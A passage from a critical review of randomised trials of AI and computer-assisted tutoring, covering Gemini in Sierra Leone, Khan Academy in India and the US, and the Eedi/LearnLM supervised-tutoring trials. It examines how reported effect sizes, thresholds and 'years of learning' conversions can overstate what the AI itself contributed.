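This calculation assumes that a pupil who spent 11 hours with Gemini gained nothing. If the pupils who fell short of 12 hours instead gained 0.10 SD, the others would have gained about 0.33 SD, because some of the 0.258 would belong to the pupils who fell short. The analysis plan defined use as a number of hours and did not mention a 12-hour threshold. The report's estimate per hour is 0.016 SD, so 12 hours would be worth about 0.19 SD. That is half the figure Google advertises, and would move a pupil to about the 58th percentile. The two estimates differ so much partly because many pupils went well past 12 hours, and the threshold method attributes their entire gain to passing the threshold.

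The relevant figure for a ministry deciding whether to offer the program is 0.258 SD, which already allows for pupils who missed lessons. The 0.380 SD figure would be relevant to a ministry that could get the remaining 31% of pupils to 12 hours, but only if those pupils would respond as the others did and had gained nothing from the hours they already had. Neither figure measures how much a child would gain from studying alone with Gemini.

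Staff also affected how many pupils reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's announcement of the trial, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), contrasts the 69% who reached it with the 5% who typically use voluntary educational software as intended. But in Sierra Leone teachers scheduled the sessions during maths lessons, and the researchers worked out each pupil's hours from attendance records. The 69% therefore mostly measures whether pupils were in class when their teacher used Gemini.

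### Years of learning

Ghahramani also equates 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, and Google's website equates the larger estimate with 1.8 to 2.5 years. Such conversions divide an effect by the amount that pupils normally gain in a year, so a program seems to add more years where pupils normally learn less. These figures imply that pupils in low- and middle-income countries gain about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. At the American rate of progress, which equates Bloom's 2 SD with about five years, 0.258 SD is worth less than eight months.

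Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. At the slower rate of 0.15 SD a year, the confidence interval for the Sierra Leone result runs from about two months of learning to more than three years. Gemini classes in grade 8 finished about 0.35 SD ahead of their comparison classes, but those in grade 7 finished 0.08 SD behind. On Google's conversion, the grade 7 pupils lost four to six months of schooling in an eight-week program. That loss is not credible, particularly with only 16 grade 7 classes in the trial, but it comes from the same arithmetic as the gain of 1.2 to 1.7 years.

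The pupils also did not cover an extra year of the curriculum. Half of the test questions dealt with topics from the weeks of the trial, and the rest with other material from grades 7 and 8 and from earlier grades. Pupils took the final test as the program ended, so it is unknown whether the gain lasted. A ministry can compare 0.258 SD with the effects of other programs on similar tests, so it does not need the figure in years.

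### After-school programs in Nigeria and India

While the Sierra Leone program used existing lessons, a World Bank program in Benin City, Nigeria, added new ones. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates this program, which offered twelve 90-minute English sessions after school to pupils in nine secondary schools. The researchers randomly chose 657 of the 1,328 applicants. These pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers with three days' training gave them opening prompts and kept them on task. The other applicants had only their normal lessons, so the program offered the chosen pupils up to 18 additional hours of English.

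The offer raised English scores by 0.24 SD on a test designed for the study and by 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam. The second result is more persuasive, because the exam covered much more than the program did. Only 64% of the program group and 50% of the comparison group took the study's test, and pupils who turn up for a test may differ from those who don't. The estimated effect remained positive even when the researchers assumed that the extra pupils who turned up in the program group were its best scorers. Leaving out the largest school had more influence, cutting the effect on the full test, which also covered AI and digital skills, from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. For the World Bank, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code behind *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* and reproduced every result, which rules out errors in running the analysis but doesn't resolve the problem of missing scores.

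De Simone and colleagues equate the English gain with 1.5 years of schooling and the gain on the full test with two years. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that pupils can make years' worth of progress in weeks. The two-year figure includes pupils' answers to questions about AI, which was part of the program but not of ordinary English lessons. The researchers also estimated a gain of 0.031 SD per session attended and multiplied it by the 72 sessions that would fit into a school year, which gives 2.2 SD. That is slightly more than Bloom claimed for private tutors. The projection holds only if later sessions are as useful as the first few.

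No group in the trial received 18 hours of additional English without a chatbot. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with teachers can explain the whole effect, because other trials have found that human tutoring does little unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, and the sessions in this trial averaged 30 pupils. Their argument is reasonable but indirect, since those other trials did not test extra English in Nigerian schools. The researchers recommend adding a group taught by teachers without technology, and other groups that would separate the effect of extra time from the effect of the chatbot.

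*Disrupting Education* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports an earlier trial in Delhi that had the same difficulty with older software. The researchers used a lottery to offer free places at after-school centres that ran Mindspark, a program that sets exercises at each pupil's level. Pupils spent half of each 90-minute session on the software and the other half in a small group with a teaching assistant. After 4.5 months, lottery winners were 0.37 SD ahead in maths and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi. As in the other two trials, the researchers also estimated the effect of a set amount of attendance. They estimated that 90 days would raise scores by 0.6 SD in maths and 0.39 SD in Hindi.

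Muralidharan and colleagues argued that neither the extra time nor the assistants explained the gains. They cited a trial by James Berry and Priya Mukherjee, also in Delhi, in which after-school group tutoring did not improve learning. This is closer evidence than the Nigerian team had, because the city was the same and the pupils were of similar ages. But the two programs had different staff and lessons, and nobody assigned pupils at random to one or the other.

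The software might not work by itself even if group teaching without it does nothing. Suppose that in the invented maths service the tutors alone had left the pass rate at 50%, while the full service reached 70%. The added effect of the AI would then be 20 points, the same as the package effect. The AI-alone effect could still be anything, including zero, if pupils used the software properly only because an adult was in the room. The Nigerian team attributes its result to the chatbot and the teachers' guidance together, and suggests reading it as a sign of how far technology can raise an instructor's productivity.

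The three trials also differ in which pupils gained most, and again it is hard to say why. In Delhi, pupils of all levels gained about the same number of marks, which was a much greater relative improvement for the weaker ones. In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, stronger pupils gained more. Mindspark's exercises may suit weak pupils better than a chatbot that they have to read and question in English, or the small-group teaching may have helped them. The chat records can't explain the result in Sierra Leone, because pupils shared devices and the researchers could not match conversations to individual test scores. Several teachers there deliberately paired a strong pupil with a weak one, so some pupils may have learned more from their partner than from Gemini.

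### Clark, Kozma and the studies of ChatGPT

Education researchers debated this problem long before chatbots. In 1983 Richard Clark reviewed studies that compared teaching media and concluded that no medium improves learning in itself. Clark argued that when a new medium seemed to improve learning, it was because the teaching method or content had also changed. According to Robert Kozma's 1994 reply, Clark called media "mere vehicles that deliver instruction", with no more influence on learning than a grocery truck has on nutrition.

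Kozma's answer was that media differ in what they make possible. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) summarises his position as the view that a medium's particular capabilities can affect learning when a suitable method uses them. In Sierra Leone, for example, about three-quarters of Gemini's messages asked pupils questions instead of giving them the answer. This is an old method, but a teacher with 15 or more pairs of pupils cannot reply to all of them at once, and Gemini can. Clark could respond that enough human tutors could do the same, so the choice of medium is about cost and convenience. That is a weak objection to buying the software if a school can't hire 15 tutors.

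Clark's point about evidence holds even if Kozma was right about media. Kozma in effect claimed that the medium and the method interact, and a trial that changes both at once cannot measure an interaction. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that came closer to measuring one. The experiment assigned 572 students at the University of Nottingham to practise Esperanto with web browsing only, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and brief written advice on using it to learn. On a later test without AI, the students with ChatGPT and advice scored 0.86 SD higher than those with browsing only, while those with ChatGPT but no advice scored only 0.09 SD higher. The same software therefore helped a lot or hardly at all depending on the method, much as Clark would have expected. Kozma could reply that the advice was about how to use ChatGPT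 and would have been useless without it. The experiment had no group that got study advice without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much good advice helps on its own.

Many studies of ChatGPT leave even more uncertain. A review by Deng and colleagues pooled 62 of them and found an average effect of 0.70 SD, far above the usual effects of human tutoring. *ChatGPT in education* (Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues, 2025), a commentary on that review, argues that nobody can yet confidently attribute such gains to ChatGPT, and that the average could be too low or too high. According to the commentary, a study should describe precisely what the pupils did with ChatGPT, use a comparison group that makes sense, and measure learning. A study fails to measure learning properly if pupils still have ChatGPT during the test, because their scores then partly reflect the help they are getting.

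Lawson and colleagues then examined the studies in Deng's review and in a second review, by Wang and Fan, which its journal retracted in April 2026. They checked whether the groups in each study had the same teaching methods, learning time and practice with the type of test. Many studies had changed something else along with ChatGPT, and many others did not report enough detail to tell. Both problems were common among the studies in which the ChatGPT group learned more.

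The Sierra Leone trial does better than most on Weidlich and colleagues' questions. The report describes the lessons in detail, and pupils took an outside organisation's test without using Gemini. The comparison classes were the right ones for a ministry choosing between the program and normal lessons. But to support a claim about Gemini itself, the trial would have needed comparison classes that had the same pair work, prepared questions and tablets, but used ordinary exercises instead of the AI.

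## Trials that separate educational software from the people who run it

Researchers can separate the effect of software from that of staff by changing one and keeping the other the same. In the invented maths service, tutors add 16 points when everyone has the AI, and the AI adds 10 points when everyone has a tutor. Education researchers have run both kinds of trial with software that has no generative AI, such as Khan Academy's maths videos and exercises.

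### Supervisors for software that schools already had

In 2022 the social welfare department of Uttar Pradesh, India, began offering Khan Academy in 105 government boarding schools. Teachers got training, a helpline and advice to schedule one or two sessions a week. In the 2023–24 school year, only 44% of the 27,309 registered students opened the program even once. The internet and electricity were unreliable, setting up accounts took time, and teachers had other priorities.

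Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, tested the effect of adding staff in schools with access to Khan Academy. They randomly chose 28 of 83 schools to get a part-time supervisor, called a lab-in-charge, for 31 weeks. The other 55 schools kept full access to the software, with some initial training and encouragement. The supervisors scheduled two sessions a week for each class, taught pupils to use the tablets, kept them off games, chose exercises and tracked progress. They also helped run a campaign that rewarded steady practice with certificates, medals and earphones.

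Pupils in the schools with supervisors used Khan Academy for an average of 40 minutes a week, compared with 7 minutes in the comparison schools. Their maths scores were 0.33 SD higher (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.54) on a test that an independent agency wrote and outside proctors supervised. These figures cover 80 schools and exclude three comparison schools that had sent their pupils home before the final test.

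The paper's abstract instead reports a gain of almost half a standard deviation, based on a smaller sample of 74 schools. In that sample the effect was 0.44 SD, and weekly use was 47 minutes against 7. The researchers had dropped six schools because they suspected cheating on the first test. Four of the six had been assigned a supervisor, and in all four the program had broken down for reasons such as missing devices or internet access. Only one other school with a supervisor gave up, so the smaller sample leaves out most of the program's failures.

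The 0.33 SD is therefore the better estimate of what a state would get by offering supervisors. Agarwal's *What a Randomized Control Trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, Teaches Us*, an article for Khan Academy's blog, reports only results from the 74 schools, as does *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial. The analysis plan can't show which sample the researchers originally meant to emphasise, because they uploaded it in July 2025, months after the final tests, according to the trial's registration (Oreopoulos, 2024, *In-School Support to Teachers for Implementing Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*).

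Both estimates also leave out many pupils. In the 80 schools, about 42% of registered pupils in the supervised group and 46% in the comparison group have no final score. The similar rates make serious bias less likely, but the result describes only the pupils who stayed to take the test.

Because every school had the software, the trial measured what the supervisors added to it, like the 16 points that tutors add in the invented service. No school had supervisors without Khan Academy, so the trial can't show whether the supervisors needed the software. If they had run two sessions a week with printed exercises, they might have raised scores by 0.33 SD anyway, which would mean the software added nothing. Or they might have achieved very little without good exercises to hand out or a quick way to see who was stuck.

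Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that the central constraint is organisation, not technology or content. The trial shows that organisation was one constraint, but it can't show that better software would have made no difference, because no school got better software. Agarwal describes the same result as what happens when schools use Khan Academy as intended, which credits the platform with a difference that the supervisors made. The low scores in the comparison schools don't show that the software is useless, since pupils there hardly used it.

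The supervisors' contribution combined several effects. In the 74 schools they added 37 minutes of maths practice a week, 15 of them after school or in the holidays, so some of the gain may come from doing more maths. It is less clear whether the other 22 minutes replaced regular lessons. The paper describes Khan Academy as a substitute for regular instruction, but Agarwal, one of its authors, writes on the blog that it supplemented lessons. The comparison schools also lost some of the help they had received the year before, and nobody actively promoted the program there. A state that still provides that help might gain less by adding supervisors.

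The support cost about $14 per pupil for seven months. Supervisors' pay and training made up 61% of this, and the rest went on management, monitoring and the rewards campaign. Khan Academy is free, so judging contributions by their share of the budget would give the software no credit. The budget is therefore no better a guide to the software's effect than the blog post.

### Coaching teachers in Texas and Tennessee

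In the United States, Oreopoulos and a different group of colleagues tried helping the teachers instead of supervising the pupils. Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*, give the effect on maths scores as 0.12 to 0.22 SD. Yet J-PAL's *The Impact of Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning* reports no statistically significant difference across the full sample in Arlington, Texas, where the main trial took place. A summary from one of the trial's funders, Overdeck Family Foundation's *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*, agrees with J-PAL. All three accounts are accurate, because the range in the paper's abstract leaves out the full-sample result:

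| | Pupils | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Average Khan Academy practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arlington, grades 3–8 | 10,979 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 | (see below) |
| Arlington, grades 3–6 | 7,234 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.24 | 35 minutes a week |
| Arlington, grades 7–8 | 3,745 | −0.17 | −0.57 to 0.22 | 8 minutes a week |
| Nashville, grades 6–8 | 1,130 | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.32 | 38 minutes in total |

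The Arlington trial covered 224 maths teachers who had volunteered. Half of them got a coach, usually a university student, who met them online for about 30 minutes a week at first and helped them plan Khan Academy sessions and follow up with struggling pupils. The target was an hour of practice a week. The other teachers' classes hardly used Khan Academy, even though it is free. The trial therefore comes close to measuring the combined effect of coaching and software.

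The lower end of the published range, 0.12 SD, is the result for grades 3 to 6 after adjusting for pupils' characteristics. The upper end comes from a one-week experiment in Nashville, Tennessee, in which each pupil practised one of two maths topics on Khan Academy and then answered three questions on each topic. Pupils did 0.22 SD better on the topic they had practised. All of them used the software, and the researchers did not vary whether teachers had help, so the experiment shows only that practising a topic for a week is better than not practising it, and practice on a worksheet might have worked as well.

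There is a reasonable case for looking at the younger pupils separately. Their schools set aside 70 minutes a day for maths, compared with 50 in grades 7 and 8, and they practised more than four times as much. Coaching can hardly help through software that pupils don't open. But getting pupils to practise was the coaches' job, so low use in the older grades is a failure of the program and should count in the estimate of its effect. The public part of the trial's registration (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and Price, 2021, *Khollaboration with Khan Academy*) doesn't mention a separate analysis of grades 3 to 6.

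The difference between the age groups could also be due to chance, since it is 0.29 SD with a margin of error of about 0.41 SD either way. The trial provides some evidence that coaching helped in grades 3 to 6, but does not show that it works better there than in grades 7 and 8. A district planning to coach teachers in all six grades should base its expectations on the 0.03 SD estimate.

The researchers also calculated a larger figure, 0.31 SD, for classes in grades 3 to 6 that averaged at least 35 minutes a week. As with the 12-hour threshold in Sierra Leone, this assumes that classes below the threshold gained nothing.

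Interviews suggest that the teachers contributed a good deal. Those whose classes practised most tended to set a regular time for practice, check each pupil's progress and offer rewards, including sweets that one teacher paid for personally. When asked why their class had practised so much, one teacher replied, "Maybe I just have an expectation that it gets done." The researchers could not establish whether coaching can make other teachers more like this one.

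### Khan Academy in ordinary classrooms

A trial that adds supervisors or coaches can't show how much schools would gain from the software with only their existing staff. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, estimated that gain from three years of records on more than 200,000 American students. The study compared the same teacher's classes in years when they used Khan Academy more and years when they used it less, so it was not a randomised trial.

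They also measured each student's exposure by how much the rest of the class practised, so that a keen student's extra practice would not count as evidence for the software. An average class practised for 6.6 hours a year, about 11 minutes a week, with an estimated gain of 0.031 SD. At the recommended 30 minutes a week, the projected gain was 0.085 SD.

Khan Academy's earlier as-used estimate for students who practised at least 30 minutes a week was 0.26 SD, about three times as large. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier one compares everyone above 30 minutes with light users. But much of the gap is probably due to differences between the students who practise a lot and those who don't.

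The new method doesn't rule out every other explanation, because a teacher may use Khan Academy more in a year when something else has also improved. Yamkovenko writes in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that the researchers checked reading scores, which did not rise when maths practice did. This makes a general improvement in teaching less likely, but a new maths coach who promoted Khan Academy and helped with lessons would raise maths scores and leave reading unchanged. Yamkovenko, who works for Khan Academy, lists training in the software among the likely reasons for greater use. The 0.085 SD effect may therefore partly reflect implementation support. Outsiders can read the analysis code in the study's replication package (2025), but the data are not public.

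Even so, the American estimate helps interpret the Uttar Pradesh trial. In its 74-school sample, supervisors added about 19 hours of practice per pupil. At the American rate, 19 hours would raise scores by about 0.09 SD, but the measured effect was 0.44 SD. Pupils with supervisors also got more out of each hour, becoming proficient in about three skills instead of two. If that made each hour 50% more valuable, the predicted gain would still be only about 0.13 SD.

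The remaining gap could come from differences between the two countries' pupils, schools and tests. The supervisors may also have contributed to it in ways that minutes on the software don't capture, for example by matching exercises to recent lessons. Agarwal writes on the blog that students learned more because they practised more. That may be right, but only if an hour of practice produced several times as much learning in Uttar Pradesh as in an American classroom.

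### Software against paper

The main feature of a trial in rural China by Ma, Fairlie, Loyalka and Rozelle is the condition missing from Uttar Pradesh, organised practice without software. *Isolating the "Tech" from EdTech* (2024) describes the experiment, which involved about 4,000 pupils in grades 4 to 6. One group had additional sessions with educational software, another had additional sessions with workbooks that covered the same content in the same amount of time, and a third had neither.

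The software improved results compared with ordinary practice, but it generally had little or no advantage over the workbooks. Most of the technology's apparent effect in the first comparison was therefore due to the extra practice that came with it.

Workbooks can match a program's content only if the program gives most pupils much the same exercises, so this comparison can't show whether software that adapts to each pupil is better than a workbook. It also doesn't measure whether teachers save time when a computer does the marking.

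Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues summarise two small American experiments with ASSISTments, a maths homework program, that had far more favourable results. In the first, 28 fifth graders did one homework assignment on the program and another on paper, with identical problems. They gained 0.61 SD more from the computer version, although the analysis included only pupils who had at least started using the program. In the second, 61 seventh graders got feedback either immediately from the program or the next day on paper, and immediate feedback raised scores by 0.53 SD.

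Both experiments lasted about a week and tested exactly what pupils had just practised, which tends to produce large effects. In two longer trials, schools that got ASSISTments along with training scored 0.18 and 0.10 SD higher than schools that did not. The second experiment still suggests that software, unlike a workbook, can correct a mistake before the pupil repeats it.

### Replacing some of the staff's time

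*Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* (2024), by Monica Bhatt and colleagues, tests what happens when software takes over some of the teaching in a cheaper version of Saga Education's tutoring. Instead of seeing a tutor every day, students alternated between a tutor and maths software, so each tutor could serve twice as many students. The researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 high school students in Chicago and New York to this program or to what their schools ordinarily provided.

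The program raised maths scores by about 0.23 SD among students who took part and cost roughly 30% less than the original. Earlier studies of Saga had found gains of 0.16 to 0.37 SD, so replacing half of the tutor's time with software may have reduced the gains little or not at all. However, the trial did not randomly assign any students to the original version, so the comparison relies on studies of different students in different years.

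Whether the cheaper version is better value depends on where the original's gain falls in that range. At 70% of the cost, a gain of 0.23 SD gives more learning per dollar if the original's gain is below about 0.33 SD (0.23/0.7). If the original's gain is 0.37 SD, the cheaper version is slightly worse value, although a district that can't find enough tutors might still prefer it.

The trial also can't show that the software did the work of the absent tutor, because it had no group that saw a tutor on alternate days and did ordinary classwork on the others. If seeing a tutor half as often is nearly as good as seeing one every day, the software could have contributed very little while appearing to replace half of the tutor's work.

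Software has done less well when it has replaced teachers' lessons. *Are Public Schools Ready to Integrate Math Classes with Khan Academy?* (Ferman, Finamor and Lima, 2020) studied primary schools in Brazil where teachers swapped one maths class a week for a session on Khan Academy. Pupils' attitudes to maths improved but their average scores did not. There were signs that the sessions harmed classes that had trouble getting access to computers and helped the rest. *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning* (Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues, 2020) found that replacing a little traditional work with software helped, but replacing more made no further difference or did harm. A result like Saga's therefore can't be extended to a program that removes the tutor altogether.

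The staff who supervise educational software may not need to be teachers. A trial in El Salvador, which Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues also summarise, gave primary pupils additional maths lessons with a teacher alone, a teacher using Khan Academy, or a technical assistant supervising Khan Academy. All three groups did better than pupils without the additional lessons, and those using the software did about 0.08 SD better than those with only a teacher. The design is unusually informative because it varies both the software and the kind of adult. But an adult was present in all the additional lessons, so the trial did not measure the effect of software alone.

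Mindspark, an Indian program, provides some evidence of what can happen when a school system cuts back on such adults. After the after-school trial in Delhi, it moved into government schools with computer labs, changed timetables and a supervisor to keep the labs running. Pupils there gained 0.22 SD in maths over 18 months. Oreopoulos and colleagues report that when the program reduced the supervisors' presence in the third year, use initially fell by about half. The reduction was not randomized, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. Use recovered after several months of intensive monitoring, which also requires staff.

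## Trials of AI tutors working with human tutors

In the invented maths service, a tutor reads every hint that the AI drafts and decides whether to send it. In 2025 Google and Eedi, a British company that runs a maths practice website, tested a nearly identical arrangement. Their trial measured what AI drafts add to the work of expert tutors, but several later accounts cite it as evidence of what an AI tutor can do on its own.

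### The first Eedi trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The pupils used the Eedi website for an hour a week in maths lessons. Each wrong option in its multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misconception, so a wrong answer suggests what the pupil has misunderstood. Whenever a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the website offered help, and the researchers varied the kind of help.

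Researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to pre-written hints, which were Eedi's ordinary practice, and the other 74 to tutoring by text chat. Each time one of those 74 pupils needed help, the website randomly connected them to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, supervised by a human tutor. The supervising tutor had to approve, edit or replace each LearnLM message before anything was sent to the pupil. The 17 tutors were all experienced teachers and switched between the two kinds of session on the same day. This version of LearnLM was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from around the start of 2025 that newer models have long since surpassed.

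The second random draw was made separately for each session, so the trial compares AI and human tutoring using the same pupils and tutors. This makes it more informative than its size suggests. But no pupil had only one kind of tutoring, so the trial can't show the effect of a full term of either.

Pupils saw the same screen in both kinds of session, and the model was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, so excitement or suspicion about AI can't explain the results. But pupils may behave differently in a service that openly uses AI without tutors.

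| | Pre-written hints | Human tutor alone | AI with a tutor supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer on retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right answer to any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right answer to the first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The retry results show mainly that a conversation works better than a written hint. Pupils answered the same question straight after help, with one wrong option already ruled out, so even a guess would succeed a third of the time. A tutor could lead a pupil to the right option without teaching much. The result on the next topic is a better measure of learning because the pupil faced a new question before getting any help with it, though it is still based on only one question, answered the same day.

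### The 93.6% probability

Pupils did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic after supervised AI sessions than after sessions with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the AI drafts may have helped a lot, made no difference or done slight harm.

Google and Eedi also report a 93.6% probability that supervised AI was better, based on a Bayesian analysis. This kind of analysis gives some weight to every possible size of difference, then shifts the weight towards the sizes that fit the data. The starting weights covered such a wide range that they had little effect on the result, and 93.6% of the weight ended up on differences above zero. That figure includes any advantage, however small. The probability that the advantage is at least 5.5 points is about 50%. A conventional significance test would give a p-value of roughly 0.13, above the usual threshold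 of 0.05.

Someone with firmer expectations would reach a different probability that the AI helped. Expert tutors beat pre-written hints by only about 4.5 points, so it was reasonable to doubt beforehand that AI drafts would add more than that. A reader who was 95% sure beforehand that the true difference lay within 6 points of zero should now be about 84% sure that the AI helped, with a best estimate of 2.3 points.

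The comparison also leaves out sessions after which the pupil did not try the next topic that day. Pupils tried it after 75% of the sessions with a human alone (376 of 504) and 70% of the supervised sessions (328 of 467). If weaker pupils were more likely to stop after a session with the AI, the comparison would make the AI look better than it was. However, the gap between 75% and 70% could easily be due to chance.

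If the advantage is real, it may come from the teaching method. The model had instructions to teach by asking questions, while the experienced tutors tended to find the misconception and fix it as fast as they could, according to a working hypothesis from Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, in the company's *Five Things I Learned from Bibi Groot*. Groot also told a reporter that pupils had longer conversations in the supervised sessions (The 74, *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds*). Clark would have objected that tutors told to ask more questions and take more time might have done as well without AI, though tutors with several pupils waiting may not have that time. One tutor said the AI gave the kind of feedback they would like to give if they had more time.

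Groot gave The 74 a different explanation, crediting detailed information about each pupil's past and future topics. The first trial didn't vary how much the model knew about a pupil, so it can't test this explanation.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. The report's headline approval rate is 76.4% because it also counts drafts in which the tutor changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Eedi reported 82.3% in a press release, which is hard to reconcile with the report, since counting every draft with edits of up to ten characters as approved would raise the rate to only 79%.

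Tutors most often edited the model's messages to fix the pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. The model kept asking questions after pupils had worked out the answer and wanted to move on, and tutors stepped in before the pupils lost patience. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. The report's main text gives pacing and social and emotional nuance as the two main reasons for edits, but its appendix shows that clarity was a more common reason than tone. A later audit found only five factual errors and nothing harmful.

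Tutors who intervene in 25.6% of messages intervene in a much larger share of conversations. In a conversation with eight drafts, they would change about two on average. If edits fell at random, fewer than one in ten such conversations would reach the pupil exactly as the model wrote them.

The drafts that tutors approved do not show how the model would have performed without the tutors, because the tutors' changes also affected how the conversation continued. For each new draft, the model received the conversation so far, including those changes. If a tutor let a frustrated pupil move on, the model never had to respond to what the pupil would have said otherwise.

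It is also uncertain whether the edits helped. In one of the report's examples, a pupil had the right answer and the model's draft asked the pupil why it was correct. The tutor replaced the question with an explanation. That may have kept the pupil from giving up, but it also removed the kind of questioning that Groot thinks gave the AI its advantage. The researchers would have had to send some drafts unedited to find out which effect was larger.

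### The missing AI-only condition

The first Eedi trial fills three of the four conditions:

| Right answer on the next topic | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No tutor** | 56.2% (hints) | Not tested |
| **Tutor** | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The package effect is 10 points, and the added effect of the AI is 5.5 points. The effect of the AI alone is unknown. If unsupervised drafts would also have led to 66%, the tutors' supervision contributed nothing to this outcome. The AI would have had no effect on it without a tutor if the result had been 56%. Eedi's press release describes the AI as an amplifier that doubled the human tutor's impact, which suggests a positive interaction. But if the AI alone had reached 61.7%, the two effects would have added up without any amplification.

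Other descriptions of the trial claim more for the AI. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* concludes that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", a few lines after explaining that a human tutor reviewed its messages. It cites the approval rate and the pupils' results, both of which depended on tutors who could change any message they disliked. In the press release, Eedi's chief executive, Ben Caulfield, calls the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely deliver tutoring of the same quality at a scale and cost that makes it available to everyone. The same release describes the research as a small exploratory trial of a "human-AI team". Eedi's *LEARN*, a page for prospective partners, advertises an AI tutor "as effective as our best human tutors at a fraction of the cost", and says further down that human tutors approve each response.

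The only cost estimate in the technical report comes from a simulation after the trial, in which six tutors taught while six others played pupils. Supervised sessions took longer (5.1 minutes instead of 3.9), but tutors could handle more of them at once (3.5 instead of 2.3). Tutors could therefore complete about 41 sessions an hour instead of 35, which lowers the cost of a session from £1.00 to £0.86. The AI costs less than half a penny per session and the rest is the tutor's pay, so a large saving would require tutors to leave some messages unread. The simulation stopped when tutors could no longer cope, so it measured how many pupils they could handle but not how well pupils would learn from such a busy tutor.

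### The second Eedi trial

Eedi began a larger trial with Google DeepMind in April 2026. The plan in the registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), was to recruit about 1,200 pupils, and Eedi's *Launched* puts the number at 1,525, in ten UK schools. It has four groups:

- Pupils in the first group get Eedi's standard videos and practice questions.
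- The second group has an AI tutor that knows the current question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception.
- The third group has the same AI tutor with additional information about the pupil's past work.
- The fourth group has a human tutor without AI.

This design fixes several weaknesses of the first trial. Each pupil stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company. Comparing the second and third groups will also test Groot's idea that knowing the pupil makes the AI more effective. Human tutors again review every message from the AI in both groups, so the trial will give a better estimate of the AI's added effect but will not estimate its effect alone. *Launched* correctly describes the question as what AI tutoring contributes "on top of human tutoring alone". Neither *Launched* nor the registration names the model.

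Even if pupils with AI and human tutors got the same average results, the true difference could be sizeable. The researchers chose the group sizes mainly to compare the two versions of the AI, and planned for 375 pupils in each AI group but only 225 with human tutors. If earlier scores explain half of the variation in results, as the researchers assumed, the margin of error for the difference between one AI group and the human-tutored group would be about 0.12 SD either way. That is nearly as large as the average effect of human tutoring in the largest programs.

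Eedi first promised results for summer 2026 and later for September. They do not seem to have appeared by early December.

The company is moving towards less human supervision. *Five Things I Learned from Bibi Groot* describes a future version in which the AI runs independently and alerts a human moderator when a conversation goes off track. An American trial that started in September 2026 already gives people a different role. According to its registration, *Bridging the Gap*, an AI tutor opens a conversation after a wrong answer, and a live human tutor joins when a pupil asks for help. Teachers also get emails with teaching tips, so any gain in learning will be the combined effect of the AI tutor, the human tutors and the emails.

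### AI that advises the tutor

With Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford University, the tutor instead runs the conversation and can press a button to get three suggested replies, then use, edit or ignore them. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it in the spring of 2024 (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2025), so its model is even older than the one in the first Eedi trial. The tutors worked for FEV Tutor, a company that taught maths by text chat, and the 1,013 pupils were mostly from low-income families in one school district in the southern United States.

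The researchers randomly assigned tutors, not pupils. Of the 783 tutors who took part, 388 had the tool and 395 did not. FEV Tutor matched pupils with whichever tutor was available, so a pupil might have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next. Stanford SCALE wrongly says in its summary that the researchers randomly assigned pupils.

At the end of each lesson, pupils took a short test called an exit ticket. They passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who did not, a gain of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 7). This is an intention-to-treat effect, because it counts sessions in which the tutor never pressed the button. Wang and colleagues also estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. Together, the two figures imply that tutors used it in about three in ten sessions.

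As with the threshold in Sierra Leone, the larger figure assumes that the tool made no difference in the other sessions. That may be wrong, since a tutor who learned a good question from one suggestion could ask it again without using the tool. Tutors with the tool also received extra training in how to use it, although the researchers think this had little effect because all the tutors had already had similar training in teaching methods.

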